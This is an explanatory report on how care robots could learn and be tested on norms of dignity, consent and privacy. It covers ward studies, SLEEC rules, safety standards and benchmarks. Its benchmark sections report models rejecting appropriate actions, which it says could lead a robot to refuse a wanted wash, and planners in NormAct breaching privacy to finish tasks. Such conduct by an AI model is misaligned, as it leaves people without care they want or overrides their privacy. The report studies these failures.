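*The use of restrictive practice in the care of people* (Northcott, Featherstone and Mwale, 2025) draws on 225 days of observation on nine English hospital wards. It concludes that every person with dementia on the wards experienced some form of restraint, most of it unrecorded. Its broad definition of restraint includes physical restraint, sedation, and routines and staff attitudes that keep people under control. One such routine was the expectation that patients with dementia would stay in bed or beside it.

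Suppose a patient wants to walk to the window and the way is clear, but a nurse guides him back to his chair every time. A learner using constraint inference would probably infer that patients must not leave the bedside. That would correctly describe the ward's norm, but a robot that acted on it would help to keep the patient at his bedside.

More time would not necessarily change such a norm. In *Pad cultures*, a study of continence care on hospital wards, an observer describes a quiet day with empty beds. Staff had put the patients with dementia in continence pads and left them alone in bed. Having fewer patients and tasks made the day easier for staff but did not lead to more care. This is one field note, though it fits the study's wider account of patients who hardly moved all day. Such findings also come from ordinary hospitals. *Privileges, and Permissions*, another study of control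 over people with dementia, used three hospitals that the researchers chose as average.

### Averaging two carers

Suppose a developer records both hurried and unhurried carers and hopes that the good practice will outweigh the bad. After asking whether she may begin, an unhurried carer waits six seconds for the man's answer, and a hurried one waits one second. Unhurried carers made 60% of the recordings. A robot trained by behavioural cloning to minimise the average squared error will choose the waiting time t that minimises

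0.6 × (t − 6)² + 0.4 × (t − 1)²

The solution is the weighted average, 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1, or 4 seconds. If the man needs five seconds to reply, the robot asks its question, gives him time to think, and folds back the blanket a second before he speaks. None of the carers did that, and it may even be ruder than what the hurried carer did, since the man could tell that she wasn't really asking.

Some learning methods reproduce the whole range of recorded behaviour instead of its average. Trained with one of these, the robot would wait six seconds on three mornings out of five and one second on the other two. It would accurately copy the ward's carers and still ignore his answer 40% of the time.

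Care aides seem to differ in how much they rush and what care they leave unfinished. Angel, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Patterns of Rushed and Unfinished Care Among Care Aides in Nursing Homes*, used statistics to sort 3,546 aides into four groups. One group rushed and omitted a lot of care, and another did little of either. The other two rushed at high or medium rates, and left social care unfinished more often than physical care. A learner could perhaps find such groups statistically in recordings, but someone would still need to tell it which group to copy.

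### Who demonstrates

The two caregiving datasets that measure touch avoid the worst of these problems, because the demonstrators were not working a busy shift. But the demonstrators were a narrow group. All 21 therapists in OpenRoboCare were women, and 19 were final-year students. The bathing study by Lakshmipathy and colleagues had three clinicians, all women aged 30 to 32.

This partly reflects who does care work. In *Characteristics and Work Life Quality of Nursing Home Care Aides in Canada*, 89% of the aides surveyed were women. A random sample of three aides from that group would be all women 71% of the time, and a sample of 21 would be all women about 9% of the time. A small pool can easily include no men even if nobody means to exclude them.

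Such pools can probably represent a good deal of technique, though technique depends partly on the carer's body. Liang and colleagues note that some ways of moving a person work best when the carer is the larger of the two, while others suit a much smaller carer. Students have had less time to pick up a busy ward's shortcuts, but also less time to learn from patients. The other two therapists were fully qualified, and the most experienced had worked for more than 40 years.

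Liang and colleagues list efficiency among the therapists' guiding principles. Efficiency has a medical purpose, since delays can make people with severe mobility limitations dizzy or lower their blood pressure. But therapists working with manikins don't have to wait for answers, so a robot that copied their pace might hurry a real person.

Preferences about the carer's sex are harder to represent. Some people will let only someone of their own sex wash them. Three of the six volunteers in the bathing study were men, but a man who objected to a woman washing him would presumably not have volunteered. The recordings include no male clinicians, so they also cannot show how a man washes a woman, or how he responds when she would rather have a female colleague. Adding male clinicians would solve only part of this, because that conversation usually takes place before the washing starts.

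It is also unclear how such a preference applies to a robot. A woman who wants a female carer may not mind a machine but may object strongly if a man is operating it from another building.

Ideas of modesty also differ between cultures. The therapists in OpenRoboCare brushed the hair of a manikin seated in a wheelchair. For a woman who covers her hair in front of strangers, brushing may need as much privacy as a bath. A robot trained on these recordings would not learn from them to treat uncovered hair as exposure. Recruiting demonstrators from more backgrounds would help only if they also cared for people who mind having their hair seen, because even a carer who knows the norm has no reason to follow it with a manikin.

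### Better demonstrators and better judges

Recording only excellent carers should remove much of the careless work. Developers could find these carers by asking colleagues whom they would trust with a close relative, as the researchers in Catalonia did to find expert nurses. This method is less reliable for excluding bad norms, because the colleagues share them. For example, on a ward that keeps people with dementia in bed, the most admired nurse may be the one who does so most kindly.

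General skill with people also has limits. *How do family carers and care-home staff manage refusals* reports interviews with 12 care assistants and 20 family carers of people with advanced dementia, who considered knowing the person central to handling refusals. An expert who comes in for a recording session doesn't know the person. A daughter who has washed her father for years may be better than the expert at teaching a robot to wash him, but worse at teaching it to wash anyone else.

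Developers could also train the carers before recording them. *Compassionate care intervention for hospital nursing teams caring for older people* reports a pilot trial of such training. Afterwards, observers rated 8% of interactions as negative on the wards that received the training and 12% on the others. The odds of a negative interaction were not significantly lower after the researchers adjusted for other differences, so a developer could not count on training alone.

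The people receiving care could also rate the demonstrations, which could reveal when a wash that looked competent on video felt humiliating. Older patients can tell one failing from another. In *Nurses' and older patients' perspectives on missed nursing care*, they gave missed mouth care an average score of 3.44 and slow responses to the call light 1.20, with higher scores meaning more frequent problems.

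Patients may hesitate to give a low rating to a carer they will need again tomorrow. Someone who has known only hurried baths may think a hurried bath is fine. Many people with advanced dementia can't give a rating at all. Trained observers could partly stand in for them, since Bridges and colleagues report a reasonable correlation between observers' ratings and patients' ratings. But that correlation comes from patients who could give ratings, so it is least informative about those who can't.

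### Learning from poor examples

Instead of throwing hurried recordings away, a developer could ask people to compare them with better ones. The learner then looks for a reward R that explains the choices. A common formula for the probability that a rater prefers recording A to recording B is

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Poor examples are useful here because they show the robot what to avoid. The robot might even behave better than any of its demonstrators, which it could not do by copying their average.

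The robot might also learn to wait too long. Suppose the learner assumes that the reward is a constant k times the length of the carer's wait in seconds, and raters prefer a six-second wait to a one-second wait nine times out of ten. Then 5k must equal the natural logarithm of 9, so k is about 0.44. The same formula predicts that raters would prefer a 20-second wait to a six-second one more than 99% of the time, but a wait that long would leave the man wondering whether the robot had broken down. To prevent this, the developer needs examples of waiting too long as well as too little, and a reward that can fall when the wait gets too long.

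Labels are an alternative to comparisons. In the compassionate care trial, observers sorted 3,109 interactions into five categories, from "positive social" to "negative restrictive". They recorded ratings rather than movement, but the same labels on video could train a robot. But a label for a whole interaction doesn't identify the moment that led to it. Half of all interactions on the wards Bridges and colleagues studied lasted 35 seconds or less, which makes that moment easier to find, but a carer can still do several things in that time. It would be better for observers to mark the moment itself, such as when the carer stopped listening.

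Bad examples are also slow and uncomfortable to collect. Observers in Bridges and colleagues' study spent 238 hours on the wards and saw 299 negative interactions. A researcher who sees a carer hurting someone should step in, which ends the demonstration. The labels can also miss problems, such as uncovered hair, if none of the raters minds them.

### Correcting the robot later

If a developer accepts a flawed dataset, correcting the robot once it is at work will be difficult, because it is hard to tell whether someone who departs from a norm is breaking it or the norm is changing. The two philosophers point out this problem, though they suggest that robots could update their norms as communities change. If aides begin leaving the door open during washes, for example, the ward may have adopted a new way of watching for falls, or the aides may be getting careless. A robot that adapts quickly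 will learn any carelessness, but if it adapts slowly, it will keep closing doors after the ward has decided to leave them open.

Feedback also comes mostly from people who are able to complain. If one resident in 20 wants her hair covered and the robot averages feedback across the ward, the 19 who don't care will outweigh her. The robot should store her wish under her name. Staff may not correct the robot's mistakes either. A new aide who sees it fold back blankets without waiting for the resident may think that is how the ward does things, and the baths she gives may become the next round of demonstrations.

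Even if correction works, the woman who covers her hair would have to object while the robot was already brushing it. A nurse could instead ask her about this on the day she arrives and enter her answer before the robot comes near her.

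## Stating care norms as rules a robot can follow

A nurse can tell the next shift in one line that a resident wants to keep her hair covered, but a robot needs that wish in a form its software can apply.

A developer could set a *numerical limit* that the robot must not exceed, such as a speed of 0.3 m/s near the bed. A *trigger rule* states what the robot must do when something happens, and lists the exceptions. For example, the robot must lift the cloth when the man pulls his arm away, unless he is having a spasm. An *open standard*, such as "respect his dignity", names a value and leaves the robot to work out what that requires.

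Lawmakers face the same choice when they write road law. Police can check a speed limit with a camera, but a driver can obey it and still drive badly. A duty to drive carefully covers every kind of bad driving, but somebody has to judge each case.

| Norm | Form that suits it | Example | What the example leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal space | Limits that change during the visit | Stay 1 m from the bed until he agrees to the wash | Whether the approach frightens him |
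| Gentleness | A limit as a backstop, and triggers for signs of pain | Lift the cloth if he flinches | How the cloth feels when he doesn't flinch |
| Deference | Triggers | If he says no, stop and offer to come back later | What counts as a no |
| Privacy | Triggers for doors and towels, limits for stored video | Cover each arm before uncovering the next | Which parts of his body he minds most |

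Open standards such as "respect his dignity" are missing from the table because nobody can measure compliance with them until someone decides what they mean at the bedside. They are still useful as a starting point for narrower rules, and in situations the rule writers did not foresee.

### Force limits and gentle touch

The best-known contact limits for robots come from factories. ISO 10218 is the International Organization for Standardization's safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 revision incorporated ISO/TS 15066, which covered robots that work beside people, according to The Robot Report.

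According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the limits in part 2 of the new edition are meant to prevent injury. Pressure limits matter most for sharp edges, and force limits for broad surfaces such as a padded arm. The standard also distinguishes contact that clamps part of the body from contact that only pushes it aside. InMotion's *Cobot Safety*, a vendor's guide, gives the ISO/TS 15066 limit for clamping the chest as 140 N, and roughly twice that for a brief push. A robot pressing a man into his mattress would be clamping him, so the lower limit would apply.

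However, ISO's *Robotics* (2025) does not apply to him because it excludes healthcare, service robots open to the public, and lifting or transporting people.

The 140 N figure would not help much anyway. It is about the weight of 14 kg, and 70 times the most force that the therapists in OpenRoboCare typically used in gentle tasks such as bathing. ISO/TS 15066 based its pressure limits on tests of when pressure begins to hurt healthy adults. A touch above the pain threshold is certainly too hard, but a touch well below it can still be rough or humiliating. Old, bruised skin may also hurt at a lower pressure than a healthy adult's.

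A robot that washes people at home is closer to the subject of ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). This standard covers robots that fetch things, assist people physically or carry them, but not medical devices. ISO is replacing it with a second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, which was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. The new edition addresses physical contact with people but also excludes medical applications, so it may not cover a robot that washes patients on a ward.

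ISO's 2024 draft of the new edition had clauses on physical contact, mental stress, force control and data privacy, but its table of contents listed no annex on contact-force limits. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that the update sets no limits and proposes no test methods for the complexities of people and robots working together. In that article, technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee argues that this is a problem. For now, a developer who wants a contact-force figure for gentle washing will probably have to measure it.

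### From a principle to a rule

Trigger rules have a more developed method behind them. In 2022, Townsend and colleagues proposed SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they express. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe how to take such rules from first discussion to a working robot. Their example is ALMI, a prototype that helps someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta, and calls for help if the person falls. The process has five stages:

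1. Developers list what the robot can sense and do. ALMI can detect a person on the floor, check whether the user is busy, and call emergency support.
2. Ethicists, lawyers, users and others turn principles into rules. They might start with autonomy, choose assent as an observable stand-in for it, and link assent to the robot's speech recognition.
3. Software checks the rules for conflicts, redundancies, gaps, and restrictions that would prevent the robot from doing its job.
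4. Engineers build the rules into the training data, and into guardrails that monitor the robot while it works.
5. Software checks a model of the robot's design against the rules.

A finished rule has a trigger and a response, and may also have a deadline and exceptions, which Calinescu and colleagues call *defeaters*. For example, when it is meal time, ALMI must tell the user so within ten minutes, unless the user is occupied, in which case it reminds them later.

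The last stage can reveal mistakes that are hard to spot by reading the rules. In one imagined design, the engineers let ALMI finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. The software produced a scenario in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the robot takes five minutes to call for help, one minute longer than the rule allows. The engineers can then correct the design before anyone falls, though the check is only as accurate as their model of the robot.

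The project stops without producing a robot if the people involved cannot agree on the rules, or if a rule depends on something the robot cannot sense. Calinescu and colleagues count this as a good outcome. A project to build a bathing robot could easily end this way, because a rule about what to do when someone pulls an arm away is useless if no available sensor can tell a refusal from a spasm.

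### When to open the curtains

The standard example of a SLEEC rule comes from a nursing home. If a resident asks the robot to open the curtains, it should open them. But if she is undressed, it should leave them closed and tell her why. If she is both undressed and highly distressed, it should open them.

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translated the rule into classical logic:

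(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

Here a means that she asks, d that she is dressed and h that she is highly distressed. The robot's possible duties are to open the curtains (o), not to open them (n) and to explain (s). The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". Once she has asked, there are four cases:

| | Not highly distressed | Highly distressed |
|---|---|---|
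| Dressed | Open | Open |
| Undressed | Keep closed and explain | Open |

Ordinary software can work out the robot's duty from these facts, and a nurse can read the table and object to it. She might well object to the bottom right-hand corner, where the robot opens the curtains on a distressed, naked woman. This sacrifices more of the woman's privacy than necessary, since the robot could offer her a blanket first. The rule could include the blanket, but only if somebody thought of it during the second stage.

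The rule also has a gap that the table does not show. Every part of the formula begins with *a*, so the rule applies only when someone has asked. A robot that opened all the curtains at seven each morning could let people in the car park see a man being washed without breaking the rule. A carer who knew why the curtains should stay closed would not need a separate rule for this, but someone has to write one for the robot, triggered by its own plan to open them.

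### A fall and a fire

Rules that make sense individually can also be impossible to follow together. Two of ALMI's original rules concern emergencies:

- If the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- If a person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for four minutes.

Suppose a man falls and says he doesn't want anyone called. The smoke alarm sounds t minutes later. The fire rule requires a call by minute t + 2, and the fall rule forbids one until minute 4. The robot can obey both only if t + 2 is greater than 4, so the rules conflict whenever the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall. (In their discussion of the conflict, Calinescu and colleagues give the danger period as three minutes and the ban on calling as three minutes, which does not match the rules they list. With a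 three-minute ban, the rules would conflict only if the alarm sounded within one minute.)

Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute.

| When the alarm sounds | Call due by | When the robot may call, with a 4-minute ban | When the robot may call, with a 1-minute ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| As he falls | Minute 2 | Never in time | Minutes 1 to 2 |
| 1 minute after the fall | Minute 3 | Never in time | Minutes 1 to 3 |
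| 3 minutes after the fall | Minute 5 | Minutes 4 to 5 | Minutes 3 to 5 |

The shorter ban resolves every case in which the alarm follows the fall. A rare conflict remains if the alarm comes first. If the alarm sounds 90 seconds before he falls and the robot has not yet called, it must call within 30 seconds of the fall but must not call for a full minute. The robot can avoid this conflict by calling as soon as it hears the alarm.

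Shortening the ban weakens deference, because the robot now has to respect the man's refusal for only one minute instead of four, even when there is no fire. After that, the rule neither requires a call nor forbids one. An exception for smoke alarms would remove the conflict and keep the four-minute ban the rest of the time. Calinescu and colleagues include such an exception when they describe how ALMI would enforce the rules.

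The fall rule has a worse flaw. It stops the robot from calling for help without the man's assent, which he cannot give if he is unconscious, when he needs help most. The revised rule requires his assent only if he is responsive, so the robot needs a way to find out, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for an answer.

A bathing robot would need to treat silence the opposite way. It should not wash the man if he doesn't answer its offer, but it should call someone if he doesn't answer after a fall. Learning what silence usually means from recordings would not be enough, because the right response depends on what the robot proposes to do and what would happen if it did nothing.

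### Enforcing the rules at work

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built software that applies SLEEC rules while a robot is working. They wrote nine rules for a humanoid robot that helps people with diabetes through diet and exercise programmes at a rehabilitation centre. The software monitors the situation, works out which rules apply, and sends the robot the required actions, which override whatever it had planned.

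Several of the rules concern care norms. If a patient cares about privacy, the robot closes the door before a training session. If the room is also too warm, it asks the patient whether the door may stay open. If the patient says no, the robot closes the door and alerts a nurse, and the session doesn't start.

The researchers generated 750 test cases by setting the conditions at random. The software chose the expected action in all 750 and took 76 milliseconds on average. A hand wiping at 6 cm/s would move less than half a centimetre in that time. But the robot also has to reach a stable state before it can safely change what it is doing, and reaching one could take much longer if it is holding up somebody's arm.

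The perfect score shows that the software applies the rules as written, but not that a robot could recognise the conditions, because the test program supplied them. Most of the testing used a small wheeled robot, and the researchers demonstrated only one rule on a humanoid. That prototype did not yet handle the time limits. Four academics who had published on SLEEC methods reviewed and improved the rules, but patients and nurses would know more about situations such as closed doors and missed lunches.

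One of the nine rules shows why a perfect score can be misleading. When a patient is not exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. The rule then lists three exceptions:

- If the patient did too few repetitions, encourage them.
- If the robot has already encouraged them, ask on its screen how they would like to continue.
- If the exercises have caused a physical problem, suspend the session and alert a nurse.

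In this system, an exception takes effect only if all the exceptions listed before it also apply. The robot therefore shows the next exercise to a patient who finishes every repetition and then has a sore knee, and encourages one who stops early because the knee hurts. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and say the robot's basic programming should handle severe problems instead. But when moderate knee pain makes a patient stop early, the robot still responds first with encouragement.

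Calinescu and colleagues describe another way to read such rules, in which the outermost exception that applies takes precedence. A robot using that reading would alert the nurse at once. The two readings always give the same answer for the curtain rule, so the difference would be easy to miss until someone wrote a rule like the one about exercise.

### Degrees of dress and distress

The curtain rule requires a yes-or-no answer, but a person can be partly dressed or somewhat distressed. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1.

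Each user scores how dressed they feel in different clothes. In the example, a dress scores 1, sleepwear 0.8, trousers 0.5, a T-shirt 0.4 and socks 0.1. The robot adds the scores, counting each kind of garment only once, and treats the user as dressed if the total reaches a threshold they chose, here 0.8. A user in a T-shirt and trousers scores 0.9 and counts as dressed, but a user in a T-shirt and socks scores only 0.5 and does not.

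This way of writing a norm lets the person it protects set the details. A woman who covers her hair could give a dress 0.6 and her headscarf 0.3, so that she would count as dressed in the dress only if she also wore the scarf. But the scores describe clothes rather than how much of the body is exposed. The man in bed might be covered to the chin by a blanket and still score 0, because a blanket isn't a garment.

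For distress, the robot uses age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. A set of rules converts these into low, medium or high distress, with typical values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the robot averages the values according to how well each rule fits. If the readings fit a medium rule to degree 0.55 and a high one to degree 0.45, the result is

(0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8) / (0.55 + 0.45) = 0.635

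Assadi and Inverardi set the threshold for high distress at 0.6, so a score of 0.635 would open the curtains on an undressed user.

The threshold brings back the sharp cutoff that fuzzy logic was supposed to soften, since scores of 0.59 and 0.61 lead to opposite actions. A robot could reduce the problem by asking her when the score is close. The choice of measurements is harder to fix. A fever raises both temperature and heart rate, while someone crying quietly might have normal readings. Assadi and Inverardi worked through an example but did not test the score on people, so we don't know how often it matches what a nurse would see.

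### Constitutions for robots

Robots that use language models can also be given rules in plain English. Google DeepMind calls a list of such rules a robot constitution. An early version, for its AutoRT system in 2024, barred robots from attempting tasks involving humans or other living things. That was prudent for robots tidying an office, but it would rule out all physical care.

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind had AI models write the constitutions from real-world data. An automatic process then amended the rules to make them more nuanced, much as people add defeaters to a SLEEC rule. The researchers tested the constitutions on ASIMOV, a collection of undesirable situations based partly on hospital injury reports. With the best generated constitution, a model's judgements agreed with people's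 84.3% of the time, more often than with human-written constitutions or with none.

An error rate of about one in six is high for a robot that is touching someone. The situations also come from injury reports, which are a good guide to scalds and falls but would not record a carer looking at a man while he washed. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), added images and video and trained models to reason explicitly about the limits of a particular robot, but it also concentrates on physical harm.

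A constitution is attractive for care norms because it can include open standards. If its constitution mentioned dignity, a model trained on many texts about modesty would probably keep a man covered on a hot afternoon, even if the constitution didn't mention towels. But nobody can list in advance everything the model will take "dignity" to require, so software cannot check a constitution for conflicts as thoroughly as it can check nine SLEEC rules. A developer could use both, with fixed rules for what must happen after a refusal and a constitution for situations the rules do not cover.

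### Recognising that someone has agreed

ALMI's rule about falls fits on one line, but much of the difficulty is in judging whether a person "assents". An experienced carer can tell a willing "oh dear" from an unwilling one, and may not be able to explain how. "Is occupied" is just as hard to judge, since a man staring at the wall could be bored, praying or trying not to be sick. A critic could say that such rules only name the carer's tacit knowledge without stating it, so the robot still has to acquire it.

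The criticism is right about the conditions but not about the responses. Developers can use demonstrations to train a detector that estimates whether the man has agreed, and use a written rule to set what the robot does next. The detector could then learn even from recordings that would be harmful for the robot to copy. In the film of the woman who kept trying to clean her relative's teeth, the older woman's "I don't want to" is a clear example of a refusal, even though the carer responded badly. Recordings of a hurried carer would also be useful, because the robot would learn from them what a reluctant resident looks like but take its waiting time from the rule.

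The detector will still make mistakes, and the rule cannot correct them. Suppose the robot offers 1,000 washes, and residents accept 700 and refuse 300. If the detector mistakes 5% of refusals for assent, the robot gives 15 washes that residents refused, while its records show that it obeyed the rule every time. A stricter setting might mistake only 1% of refusals for assent but fail to recognise a quarter of acceptances. The robot would then give three unwanted washes and ask again 175 times when the resident had already agreed. Engineers can measure this trade-off, but residents and carers should have a say in choosing the setting.

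The man can also change his mind while his arm is being washed, so the detector has to keep checking after he has said yes. Calinescu and colleagues note that a robot's sensors work in fractions of a second, while consent may need renewing only every few days or weeks, but that longer interval may suit a care plan better than a wash.

Some responses contain tacit knowledge too. One rule for the rehabilitation robot is to wake a sleeping patient gently for lunch, and to alert a nurse if this hasn't worked within five minutes. The rule specifies whether to wake the patient and how long to try, but it doesn't define "gently", so somebody would have to show the robot how to do it.

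## Testing whether a robot keeps care norms

A care robot may have learned some norms from demonstrations and received others as written rules. Someone has to test whether it keeps them before it washes anyone. Tests can measure three things. *Resemblance* is how closely the robot's movements match a recorded carer's. *Judgement* is how well its software answers questions about what would be appropriate. *Conduct* is what it does when it has a job to finish and nobody mentions the norm. A robot can do well on one and badly on another. For example, it may answer correctly that the curtain should be closed while a patient is washed, but leave it open when it washes one.

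### Resemblance to a recorded carer

Resemblance to the carer's movements is the easiest to measure because the recordings already exist. The developer averages the distance between the robot's hand and the carer's on recordings held back from training.

Suppose one of these recordings lasts 20 minutes. Halfway through, the man says "no more", and the carer lifts the cloth and waits six seconds for him to go on. Robot A stays 1 cm from the position of her hand for the whole bath, except during those six seconds, when it carries on washing 20 cm away from her raised hand. Its average error is

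(1,194 × 1 + 6 × 20) / 1,200 = 1.1 cm

Robot B is clumsier and stays 1.5 cm away throughout, but it lifts the cloth when she does. Robot A gets the better score, although it kept washing a man who had told it to stop.

Scoring robots by their largest error would expose Robot A, since 20 cm is much more than 1.5 cm. But it would also penalize a robot that worked from the other side of the bed, which breaks no norm. And if the recorded carer was in a hurry, a robot that waited for the man's answer would score worse than one that didn't. Resemblance to the recorded carer can show that training has worked, but it is a poor measure of whether a robot keeps norms.

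### Choosing the right answer

Most tests of norms measure judgement. *EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) has 1,853 multiple-choice questions about first-person videos of everyday activities. The questions cover privacy, personal space, safety and politeness. For each one, a model picks the most appropriate next action from five options, and then the best justification. People got both right 92.4% of the time, compared with 53.7% for the best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over 70% of the models' errors came from their reasoning about norms, and fewer than 25% from misperceiving the scene.

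Newer models come closer to human performance on a similar but easier task. In *RobotEQ-Video*, Che, Lian and colleagues (2026) asked models to watch short clips and judge whether a robot's proposed action would be appropriate. The best model, GPT-5.6-Luna, scored 79.5 on a combined measure of accuracy and agreement with the annotators, compared with 86.9 for the average person. Comparing the two tests can't show how much models have improved, because a yes-or-no question is easier than one with five options.

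Most of the remaining errors were rejections of appropriate actions. On the computer-generated clips, GPT-5.6-Luna identified 85.2% of the inappropriate actions, nearly as many as people did (87.5%). But it approved only 74.0% of the appropriate ones, while people approved 89.5%. A test that counted only breaches would not reveal this bias, which might lead a care robot to refuse to wash a man who wanted to be washed.

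A high score may also depend on which norms the test includes, so a robot could have a high average and still misjudge, for example, a woman who covers her hair. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o judged situations involving five norms with 98.75% accuracy from text and 92.5% from images, but the models did worse on norms about enforcing other norms. *NormViz* (2026) reports that most of 21 vision-language models did worse on non-Western countries and the Global South. Che and colleagues used only Chinese annotators and videos of Chinese people, so their results may not carry over to other countries.

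The answer key can also be wrong. In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited EgoNormia's answers and found that people frequently disagreed with them, often because the answers gave too little weight to immediate safety and coordination. In one clip of someone mowing a lawn, the official answer is to rake up the clippings, but the *NoRA* annotators thought the person should keep mowing the current strip.

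The same researchers object to multiple choice itself, because a robot at the bedside won't be given a list of options. Their test gives a model about five seconds of video and has it propose its own actions, with supporting facts and reasons. The models were generally better at describing the scene than at finding the actions that annotators considered reasonable. But open answers are hard to mark. When three people tried 30 of the clips, their chosen actions scored only 0.257 out of 1 for agreement with the reference answers, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.370 on the full set of 190. The people probably scored low because the reference answers left out many sensible actions.

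### Waiting for enough evidence

When a man pulls his arm away, it may be too early to judge why. In *AIRIS*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether 45 models can tell when it is too early to judge a person's intention. They used 8,000 questions about 357 first-person clips, many filmed in markets, shops and workplaces. Experts marked the moment in each clip when a person's intention became clear, and the models answered using only the video up to a given moment. If a question about intention came too early, the correct answer was "insufficient evidence".

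The models often guessed anyway, committing to a specific intention on an average of 26% to 51% of the early questions, depending on the type of model. Even Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had the best overall score, did so on 42%. The researchers tested some models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and these were worse at holding back a guess when they used it.

Models were much better at judging an exchange once it was over than at choosing how to respond. The best model scored 92.3% on whether people had complied with norms of distance, demeanour and communication. No model got a complete response right more than 14.7% of the time. A complete response required choosing whether to step in, what kind of action to take, and exactly what to do or say.

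Even the best score, 14.7%, may overstate the models' ability. Several models scored exactly 14.4%, and their other results are what a model would get by never intervening. Doing nothing was apparently the right answer in about one case in seven, and a model that does nothing has no further details to get wrong. If so, the best model scored only 0.3 percentage points higher than a model that never intervenes.

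AIRIS uses recorded video and fixed answers, so the people in the clips can't react to a model's decision. Zhou and colleagues leave tests with a robot to future work.

### What planners do without a reminder

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests models on tasks where breaking a norm is one way to finish the job, whereas someone answering a question about privacy gains nothing by ignoring privacy. It has 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of 11 everyday tasks. In one task, a friend has asked the model to find his ball, which is in someone else's bedroom. The door is open, and the instructions don't mention privacy. The model can walk in and take the ball, or it can ask first.

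The model receives a first-person view of the scene and plans with a fixed list of actions, such as moving to an object, waiting or speaking to someone. Only the actions count, so a model that writes that it should respect people's privacy and then walks into the bedroom has broken the norm.

Zhao and colleagues ran GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on every scene with three levels of guidance. Without guidance, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials, complied with the norm in 24.7%, and did both in 20.3%. The most common outcome, in 779 of 1,650 trials, was reaching the goal but breaking the norm.

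A general reminder, such as "Please follow traffic rules", raised compliance to 43.9% and joint success to 34.5%. Stating the specific rule raised compliance to 63.8% and joint success to 50.6%. In the bedroom task, the models complied in one of 150 trials without guidance and in 71.3% when given the rule. They could often comply but rarely did so unprompted.

Guidance also made the models more likely to comply but miss the goal, as a bathing robot would if it protected a man's modesty but didn't wash him. This happened in 4.4% of trials without guidance and 13.2% with the specific rule. When the task was to ask for directions without interrupting a conversation, the rule raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but joint success fell from 56.0% to 42.7%.

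The researchers then gave Gemini 3 Pro other kinds of help.

| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Reached the goal | Complied | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| General reminder | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Specific rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |
| Five general norms from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Description of the relevant parts of the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
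| Hint from a small model trained for the purpose | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

Software picked five norms for each scene from the database of more than 150,000. These five hardly helped, while a description of the scene helped almost as much as the rule itself. At a bedside, a planner might benefit more from a note that the man is undressed and the curtain is open than from a copy of the ward's dignity policy.

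However, this comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Zhao and colleagues did not check whether the five norms were relevant, so the search may have failed rather than the planner. Some of the descriptions also went beyond facts. The one for the bedroom task included an instruction to consider whether to go in even though the door was open, which nearly states the norm.

Later models may do better, but in NormGym, Li and colleagues found that even Claude Opus 5 breached a norm in many of the tasks it finished.

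Of these tests, NormAct comes closest to measuring how a robot behaves, but it tests planning rather than touch. Its actions are as broad as "take the object", and the simulator carries them out, so even a perfect score would not show whether a robot is gentle.

### Comfort and politeness

Researchers in social navigation have thought more about testing robots around real people. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) proposes eight principles for a robot that moves among people: safety, comfort, legibility (making its intentions clear), politeness, social competency, understanding others, proactivity, and behaving appropriately in context. Context determines how much weight the other seven get, so a robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor can be less polite than one delivering the post.

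Some of these principles are easier to measure than others. A computer can count collisions, but comfort means the absence of annoyance and stress, so researchers have to ask people how they feel or measure their reactions. Measuring politeness often requires human ratings too. These ratings are expensive and vary a lot in small studies, so researchers also use calculated substitutes, such as how often a robot enters someone's personal space. A compromise is to train a model on many human ratings and use it to score the robot.

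Francis and colleagues also warn against testing robots on people who know them. Some of the researchers they consulted had seen robots that did well around the development team collide with visitors. The team had probably learned, without noticing, to keep out of the way. A roboticist taking the place of the man in the bed might similarly hold his arm at an angle that suits the robot. People's behaviour also changes as they get used to a robot, so a rating after one wash may not predict the rating after a hundred.

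The guidelines for studies with real robots call for informed consent, a clear reason for putting people at risk, and someone or something that can stop an unsafe action. They describe how to run tests and don't report results. They also concern robots that try to avoid bumping into people, whereas a bathing robot has to touch them.

### A proposed certificate

CRAB-H, the draft certification scheme by Eide and Holt, covers touch. Its worked example is a robot that helps someone move between a bed and a wheelchair. The robot must pass on all five counts, and a high score on one cannot make up for a failure on another.

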